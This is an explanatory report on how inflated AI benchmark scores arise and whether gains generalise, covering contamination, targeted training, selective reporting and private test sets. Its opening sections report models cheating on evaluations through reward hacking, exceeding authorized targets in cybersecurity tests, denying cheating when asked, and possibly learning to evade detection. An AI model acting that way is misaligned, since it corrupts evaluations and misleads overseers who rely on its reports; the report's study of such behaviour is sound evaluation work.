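A developer can also make a model cheat more with an instruction that doesn't mention cheating. Cursor noticed more attempts at reward hacking when its prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

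### How often models try to cheat

When a model cheats often, the tester's rule for counting those attempts can determine the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Its estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

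| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had kept trying. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

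The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which have models break into simulated systems within set rules. All five models it examined sometimes tried to break the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and attributes the differences between models largely to training. Cursor's results fit this explanation, since the effect of restricted access grew sharply between versions of Claude but not between GPT models. AISI staff read the records of test runs before publishing capability scores, so these attempts should not have inflated its results.

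Later in 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for newer models across 25 scenarios that give a model the chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported these figures:

| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
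| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Subtracting these rates from benchmark scores would be wrong, because a shortcut may fail, or the model may take it on a task it could have solved anyway. Some benchmarks also offer few opportunities for shortcuts. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate in the table, but this is little reason to doubt its DeepSWE score, because Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and the standard setup has no internet access. The same tendency would be much more reason to doubt a score from a test whose answers are online.

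The low rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that developers can train much of this behavior away. OpenAI's own tests also support this. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But METR cautions that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection. AISI found that models often failed to admit to cheating when asked, so testers can't determine which explanation is right by asking the model.

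## How much of the reported gain is inflation?

Leaked questions, targeted practice, selective reporting and reward hacking can all raise the same score, so adding up separate estimates would count some of the inflation twice. Researchers can instead estimate the total by testing models on both the original questions and new ones of the same kind, or by comparing results on benchmarks that developers promote with results on benchmarks they ignore.

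Testing a model on new questions shows whether it was recalling answers to the old ones, but a model that has practised on similar tasks will do well on the new questions too. Comparing scores on benchmarks that developers promote with scores on benchmarks they ignore can also detect practice and selective reporting. However, the two groups of benchmarks differ in other ways. For example, developers that sell programming tools promote programming tests, so a higher score on those tests may reflect a real strength.

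### New questions for old benchmarks

As with the hypothetical Larch models, the tester compares the gain on the original questions with the gain on the new ones. If an older and a newer model score O₁ and O₂ on the original questions, and N₁ and N₂ on the new ones, then

inflation of the gain = (O₂ − O₁) − (N₂ − N₁).

Extra difficulty lowers both N₁ and N₂, so most of it cancels out.

The best-known test of this kind, published before chatbots as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The models' ranking hardly changed, though, and each point of improvement on the old photographs went with about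 1.1 points on the new ones. By the formula, a ten-point gain was inflated by 10 − 11 = −1 point, so it wasn't inflated at all. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the fall in accuracy to a statistical bias in how the replication selected photographs. After they corrected for it, 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

ImageNet is an encouraging precedent, but its competitors trained on a separate set of photographs, whereas a language model may have trained on the test itself. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI measured the effect of this by having people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems matched in difficulty to the public GSM8K benchmark. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K at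 almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The largest gap was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one.

For a model that gets about 80% right on tests of this size, the gap between its scores on GSM8K and the new problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an 8-point gap is very unlikely to be chance but a 2-point gap could easily be. Models that were more likely to produce GSM8K's text word for word also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible. But models with large gaps could still solve many of the new problems.

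This method works only if the new questions are of the same kind as the originals. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The top models solved every problem in Python, but the best result in any of the strange languages was 11.2%. That 89-point drop shows how much the models depend on familiar languages. It would be a poor estimate of the inflation in their Python scores, because an experienced human programmer would also find the problems much harder in Brainfuck.

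### A common scale for models and benchmarks

A comparison of promoted and ignored benchmarks first needs a way to compare scores on tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Three of the researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and has an obvious interest in whether its scores look inflated. Their formula is

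score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The study's capability estimates are 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts that they would score about 61% and 10%.

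Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. As with Arena's ratings, this allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale, the capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the runs, so a few heavily gamed benchmarks can't have produced the trend on their own. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

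The statistical model assumes that one number describes a language model's ability, which the researchers acknowledge is untrue. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### Promoted and ignored benchmarks

Ho and colleagues then used the scale to look for gaming. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were in this promoted group, while SimpleBench and GeoBench were not. The ignored benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers restricted the comparison to benchmarks created since 2024, with nine promoted and ten ignored. The test worked as follows:

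1. Choose one benchmark as an anchor and include it in both groups, so that the two groups share a scale.
2. Estimate every model's capability from each group separately, and average the differences.
3. Repeat this with the other benchmarks as anchors and average the results.
4. Divide the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how large a difference arises by chance.

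Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the promoted benchmarks. The p-value ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, so random groups produced a difference at least this large about a fifth of the time. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them selectively.

If the 0.12 units are real, they equal two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The paper's figure of a sixth of a year fits its faster rate of 0.69 units a year after April 2024. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so even if all the inflation had arisen between those two models, it would account for only about 11% of the gain. An extra 0.12 units can still raise a single score considerably, by about 9 percentage points for a model near 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 3.

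The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that there was no inflation. The p-values allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the test could have missed, if the chance differences are approximately normal. The result depends on whether the researchers counted chance differences in both directions or only those that favored the promoted group:

| Chance differences counted | Implied standard error | Smallest effect detectable 80% of the time | Equivalent progress |
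|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.10 units | 0.27 units | 6 months |
| One direction | 0.16 units | 0.39 units | 8.5 months |

An effect of 0.3 units, more than a quarter of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, could therefore easily have gone undetected.

The method also can't detect inflation that is the same for every model. Suppose training for a benchmark adds δ units to the apparent capability of all models. The formula then contains

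α(C + δ − D) = α(C − (D − δ)),

so the software simply concludes that the benchmark is easier. Inflation that grows in proportion to capability can disappear into the slopes in a similar way. The test is sensitive only to uneven inflation, such as when one developer games a benchmark much more than its rivals do.

The grouping creates further problems. A developer may train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it, and training for a promoted coding test may also raise scores on an ignored one. Both would make the measured difference too small. But developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, so some of the difference may come from their choice of benchmarks and not from training. The study makes it unlikely that uneven gaming produced most of the measured progress up to late 2025, but it doesn't rule out inflation large enough to matter a great deal when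 comparing two rival models.

### A switch to private questions

Another check is how models' scores change when a tester stops relying on public questions. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private material now made up 40% of its combined index, double the previous share, to make the index harder for labs to game. In October it released version 5, which raised the share to 60%. That share includes CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems with public questions and secret answers, so a developer could still hire physicists to solve them.

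The gap between open and closed models widened sharply in version 5 of the index. The best open model had been 3 points behind the leader, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In version 5, the best models with downloadable weights were 26 points behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't yet available, scored 46 and was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. IT之家 concluded that private questions had removed the gains developers had made by optimizing for public ones.

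This explanation is doubtful because most of the new material was public. Artificial Analysis lists these changes to the index since version 4.3:

| Change | Weight in the index | Private? |
|---|---|---|
| Added FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | +15 points | Yes |
| Added Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | +15 points | No |
| Added HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | +10 points | No |
| Removed four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam | −35 points | No |
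| Reduced GDP.pdf (long documents) | −5 points | No |

Private material therefore rose from 45% to 60% of the index, and new public tests made up another 25%. IT之家 reported that the most obvious gaps were on two of the public tests. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. That test has a weight of 10%, so the difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

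HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have been public since 2025, so a developer relying on leaked answers should have done relatively well on it. The private programming test may also have widened the gap, since Opus 5.5 came first on it. But on the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 28% to Google's Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%, even though Argon led by 50 to 32 on the index as a whole.

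A likelier reason for the wider gap is that the new tests are harder. In April, open models were within 6 points of the leader on the index as a whole, but they were already well behind on hard tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the top three open models scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 4–12% on CritPt, while GPT-5.5 scored 44% and 27%. An index that gives more weight to such tests will show a wider gap even if no model's score is inflated.

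Closed models changed places too. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 4.5 points on the index in early September, but trails it by 8 (49 to 57) in Google DeepMind's table of version 5 scores. This 12.5-point swing between models from two leading American labs is larger than the 9-point change in the gap between open and closed models. Grading changes alone rarely have such an effect. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders and one of its tests in August, the rankings stayed largely the same and scores rose slightly. Only test-by-test results for Fable would show whether it lost ground on the private tests or the public ones.

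The effect of privacy would be easier to isolate within a single benchmark. AutomationBench, for instance, has published tasks as well as 657 private ones that Artificial Analysis uses. A tester could run every model on both sets with the same settings. If leaks had made the published tasks easier for one model, it would do better against its rivals on those tasks than on the private ones. A new private test can't show this by itself because it has no public counterpart.

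### Developers' claims and independent results

An independent score is most informative when the tester uses the same benchmark and model version as the developer, with similar settings. Independent results on other tests can still show whether the developer's chosen benchmarks make the model look better than it is.

In September 2026, Meta's comparison chart placed its Muse Spark 1.3 first on the programming benchmark DeepSWE. That week, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers on its index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Muse Spark 1.3 also scored below models from both companies on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office projects. These results are consistent with Meta's score, since a model can be best at programming and worse at office work, but a buyer who took the DeepSWE result as a general ranking would have been misled.

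OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show how the apparent size of an advance depends on the benchmark. OpenAI reported that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 32 points on SRE-Bench and by 23 on AutomationBench, but it gained only 4 points on Artificial Analysis's index and 5 on GDP.pdf. On AA-Briefcase it gained about 85 rating points, which means it would be expected to win roughly 62% of direct comparisons with Sol. All of these results may be accurate, since new models improve more at some tasks than others, but a reader who treats the largest gains as typical will overestimate the overall improvement.

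A claimed score can also differ from an independent one because the model was run at different effort settings. IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5's index score rose by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point rise is nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi. If a developer reports the score at the highest setting and an independent tester uses a cheaper one, the claimed score will look inflated even though both scores are correct.

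Some claims hold up. Google's table gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 59 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and Artificial Analysis independently ranked the model first on October 28, the day after announcing that version. Google had little chance to tune the model to that mix of tests, although several of them, or earlier versions of them, were already in use.

Government testers have also evaluated open models, but usually to compare them with rivals rather than to check developers' claims. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek V3.1 under the center's own test conditions. This would be evidence of inflation only if DeepSeek's score had fallen further below its published figure than the American models' scores had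 below theirs.

### Leading labs and their followers

The GSM1k study suggests that scores were more inflated outside the leading closed labs in 2024. Smaller developers have an incentive to game benchmarks, because a high score may be their best chance of getting attention. They may also have fewer staff to filter training data. But the models in that study are now several generations old, and recent results are less clear.

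Revelo's *Code Index* is one of the few recent tests of both groups on new tasks. It uses private sets of tasks based on established programming benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 48.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 36.7 |
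| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 36.1 |

The two Chinese models trail the leaders, but their scores don't drop sharply on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek's model nearly matches GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 is within a point of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Revelo, a commercial supplier, ran the models in different harnesses, so small differences in score mean little. Without each model's score on the original public tasks, the results also can't show how much inflation there was.

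Leading labs' scores can contain substantial inflation too. When Cursor restricted access to published fixes on SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort lost more points than Cursor's own model, and GPT-5.5 lost fewer. The losses differed as much between the two leading labs as between leaders and followers. MiniMax has been accused of capturing private questions. If proved, this would be a serious case of gaming by a follower, but it would be little evidence of how other companies behave.

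Private tests can also favor leading labs for reasons unrelated to gaming. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade the quality of the work, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Artificial Analysis rotates the graders to reduce this bias, but all three come from leading closed labs, so rotation can't remove a bias they share.

The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't justify lowering all open models' scores by a standard amount. Open models trail by more on hard academic and scientific tests, but this is at least as likely to be because they are less capable as because their scores on other tests are inflated. A modern version of GSM1k, with new tasks matched to several current benchmarks and results from both old and new models, would give a much firmer answer.

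## Do gains on one benchmark carry over to others?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

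A correlation between benchmark scores across models doesn't show that raising one score will raise the others. Children with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, but drilling them on word lists won't improve their arithmetic much. Whether a developer's gain on one benchmark carries over to others depends on why the scores are correlated.

### Extracting a general factor

Researchers summarise these correlations with a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. The common scale that Ho and colleagues used to compare promoted and ignored benchmarks assumes that such a factor exists. A table of hypothetical scores shows how the extraction works:

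| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Each benchmark has an average score of 50%. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the 12 scores and 50, which is 1,700. If every score is predicted from the model's own average, the science predictions are exact and the eight others are each off by five points, so the squared errors add up to 8 × 25 = 200. One number per model, its average, therefore accounts for 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88% of the variation.

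A second number for each model, the difference between its mathematics and programming scores, accounts for all of the remaining 12%. Models A and D are ten points better at mathematics than at programming, while B and C are ten points worse.

The usual method for this, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of the remainder, and so on. In this example the best weights are equal. Factor analysis, a related method, also gives each benchmark its own error term, so one badly worded test distorts the estimate less.

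### One large dimension and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, including only models with at least eight scores and estimating missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the main benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

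The second component was barely larger than what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why this dimension was named "Claudiness". The newest of those ten models was GPT-5, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

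Correlations also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks with results from many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a strength specific to the benchmark, and the specific strengths have a standard deviation of five points. Among models from several years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, giving two benchmarks a correlation of 225/(225 + 25) = 0.90. Among this year's leading models, it might be only five points, and the correlation would fall to 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50. A high score on one benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is better overall than its predecessor from two years ago, but much weaker evidence that it is better than its current rivals overall.

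The factor is also only as good as the tests used to calculate it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that it measures a model's tendency to score highly across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same. Its units come from modelling assumptions, so a two-point gain is not necessarily twice the improvement of a one-point gain.

### Why scores rise together

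One possible reason, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, is that models have a single underlying ability that affects everything they do. If so, a developer can improve a model only by raising that ability, which raises every score.

Under the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one through unrelated work. The scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and well-funded labs train for all the popular tests. If so, a gain on those tests would give little reason to expect improvement at anything the labs had not worked on.

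Model size and computation may also produce the correlation, since larger models trained on more data do better at nearly everything. This is compatible with the deep explanation, because extra computation may create the shared ability. It matters for gaming because a developer that raises one score by using more computation in pre-training should see its other scores rise too, but may not if it uses practice tasks instead.

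The explanations predict different results in two situations:

| Explanation | Models with equal size and computation | An unusual test that no lab has trained for |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Scores still correlated | Results follow the general factor |
| Size and computation | Little correlation left | Results follow the general factor |
| Training for every popular test | Scores still correlated, because some labs prepare more thoroughly | Results have little relation to the general factor |

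Epoch AI proposes looking for an unusual test but sees two obstacles. Outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract attention, so the best-known unusual tests are a biased sample. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training copies of one model on different kinds of task, with everything else equal, and measuring how much each copy improves at the tasks it wasn't trained on.

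The analysis treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort. Labs' heavy spending on specialised RL environments also supports this explanation, but it is only weak evidence because a lab might buy them even if the training generalised very well.

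### How much does size explain?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the results of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to naming a shape from the code that draws it. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so model size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

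The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of data. Many of the models are also probably closely related. When Ilić and Gignac studied the same leaderboard in 2024, they removed redundant models, which reduced the sample from 3,862 to 591, whereas Kearns dropped only the 181 with incomplete results. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

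Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model lets size affect capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

fₖ = wₖ log n + εₖ

sᵢ = Σₖ Lᵢₖ fₖ + eᵢ

Here n is the number of parameters, fₖ is a model's level on capability k, and sᵢ is its score on subtask i, adjusted for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten near the top and bottom of the range. The weight wₖ determines how much size affects capability k, and Lᵢₖ determines how much capability k affects subtask i. The term εₖ covers the strengths of individual models, and eᵢ covers the quirks of individual tests. Kearns used five capabilities.

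Ordinary factor analysis of the unadjusted scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. The new model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size, and that the new model removes it by treating size separately. The results only partly support this. A version with adjusted scores but no size term split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment must have caused most of the change. The three factors also still correlated with size, and the model allows them to correlate with one another, so all three could have a common cause.

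The prediction test is more informative. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, learned how those capabilities related to the held-out subtask from the lowest-scoring 80% of results, and predicted the top 20%:

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

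The new method's advantage over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. But both methods predict results better than model size alone on all 19 subtasks, so a language model's results on some reasoning tasks help predict its results on another beyond what its size would suggest. A shared ability would explain this, but so would training on many tests of this type, since all 19 subtasks belong to one well-known public benchmark.

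### Giving every model the same preparation

Moritz Hardt's research group had shown that equal practice nearly erased newer models' lead on two benchmarks. The group then studied whether it would also make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) first ranked 61 open models, without further training, on each of 24 benchmarks that come with training data. Then they trained each model separately on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, and ranked the resulting 1,464 models.

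They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

| Measure | Before shared training | After shared training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
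| Variation in scores explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

An average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Equal preparation raised the average τ to 0.76, which halves that share to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The training itself could have produced this agreement. To check, Zhang and colleagues used a test they had run before the training, which measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, the ranking on this test agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after the shared training (τ = 0.78), so the training seems to have revealed an order that already existed. The agreement was only 0.51 for models that had already been trained to follow instructions, which the researchers expected because instruction training makes models worse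 at predicting ordinary text.

The results suggest that much of the benefit of practice is specific to the benchmark. If practising for one test helped equally with all the others, unequal preparation would not make the rankings disagree. A developer that trains for a popular benchmark can therefore overtake its rivals on that benchmark without overtaking them on others. When a model ranks much higher on one famous test than on similar tests, targeted training is a likely reason.

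Gains from scale look more likely to carry over, because the first component after shared training rose with the computation used in pre-training. If one model gains five points on a benchmark through a larger pre-training run and another gains five through practice tasks, only the first gain would be good evidence of improvement elsewhere.

The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to today's agents. The smallest model had only 70 million parameters, and such a wide range makes rankings more likely to agree. But the range was the same before and after, so it can't explain the increase in agreement. Repeating the study on leading models would be difficult because some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

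### Equal preparation by reinforcement learning

The shared training in that study used example answers, but much of the recent improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared models with reinforcement learning instead. Each model first trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often to that question.

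In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared after all the models, including the base, received the same preparation, which rewarded each model for agreeing with itself. Such rewards mainly strengthen answers a model already tends to give, so the base model probably had most of the ability before this preparation. The extra reasoning training had made that ability easier to use on this type of question, which is useful to customers but is less of an advance than a 27-point gain suggests.

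The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept its lead after the preparation. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong model can add lasting reasoning ability. Their main experiments covered models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. A lab that runs reinforcement learning for far longer, on far more varied tasks, may teach its models more than these models learned.

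### Do gains spread only to tasks that are easy to score?

Training may generalise well, but mainly to other tasks that are easy to score. Developers need quick, objective feedback to tell whether a change has helped, so models improve fastest on tasks that provide it. These tasks tend to resemble exams, with a complete question, a correct answer and a way to check it. A model could become good at exam-like tasks in general, including ones it had never practised, while improving much less at deciding which problem matters or noticing that a plan no longer makes sense.

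If this hypothesis is right, the general factor is partly a factor for exam-like tasks. Comparing promoted benchmarks with ignored ones would not reveal this, because both kinds are easy to score. But the hypothesis predicts that gains will spread to easily scored tasks that nobody trains for, and several benchmarks from 2026 can be used to test that prediction.

EsoLang-Bench is a good test of whether gains carry over because labs have almost no commercial reason to train for its strange programming languages. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code projects on GitHub labelled as Brainfuck, one of these languages, compared with 684,596 labelled as Python. A program checks every solution. Given each language's documentation, with or without three worked examples, the models solved nothing beyond the easiest of four levels, which includes problems such as adding two numbers. The examples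 raised scores by 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, solving nine of 80 problems (11.2%), when it was shown how its program had failed and could revise it up to five times. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, a language written only in spaces, tabs and line breaks.

Skill in Python therefore barely carried over to another easily scored kind of programming. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its scores don't show what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do. The setup may also have lowered the scores. A programmer who had to write a lot of Brainfuck would probably build a tool to translate from an easier language, but the models had to write each program directly.

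*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a similarly wide gap in vision, this time between models and people. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 questions on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, and accepts only exact answers. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 answered three (3.5%), despite its strong results in reasoning and programming.

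Results were better on the latest of these tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These five, at least, had progressed on hard problems and were also good at simple ones.

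The same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Part of this fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will answer four independent questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time. The 85.8% figure still matters to a company that wants to automate a job without checking every result. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

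Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts in May and June 2026. High scores in November don't necessarily mean that models improved greatly in between, since one wrong answer from the weakest of the five was enough for a question to qualify. Because of this selection, the exam also can't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. EsoLang-Bench has a similar limitation because its languages are difficult by design.

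These results are evidence that gains don't spread freely among easily scored tasks. Tasks involving unfamiliar programming languages and fine visual detail were both easy to score, but gains on other tasks had carried over to them only partly or hardly at all. Whether gains carry over seems to depend more on how closely a task resembles the training data than on how easily a program can check it.

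None of these benchmarks tests whether gains carry over poorly to tasks that are hard to score. To test this, researchers could give an older and a newer model pairs of tasks on the same subject, one that can be checked automatically and one that needs judgement. For example, one task might be to fix a bug and the other to decide which of 20 complaints a team should deal with first. Experts could then pick the better answer to each task without knowing which model wrote it, which would measure both kinds of task on the same scale. If they preferred the newer model's fixes 80% of the time but its decisions only 55% of the time, that would strongly support the hypothesis.

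## Do the gains hold up outside benchmarks?

Open mathematical problems help to show whether high scores in mathematics come from ability or from recall, because nobody has a solution that could leak into training data. A referee or a computer can still check a proof about as easily as an exam answer. Paid work tests whether a model can do a job well enough for a customer to accept the result. The evidence from 2026 that the gains hold up is very strong for open problems and much weaker for paid work.

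### Hard problems with known answers

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote and solved for the benchmark. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score in July 2025, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that later that month the model solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

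The benchmark changed in between. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, as it explains on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) compared GPT-5.5's scores before and after the correction, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an earlier result for GPT-5 Pro:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
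| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | About 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Correcting the test doubled GPT-5.5's score without any change to the model, so many of the errors must have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The correction accounts for about 37 of the 91 points between the top and bottom rows. Older models would presumably have scored higher on the corrected test too, so the real gain is smaller than 91 points, though still very large.

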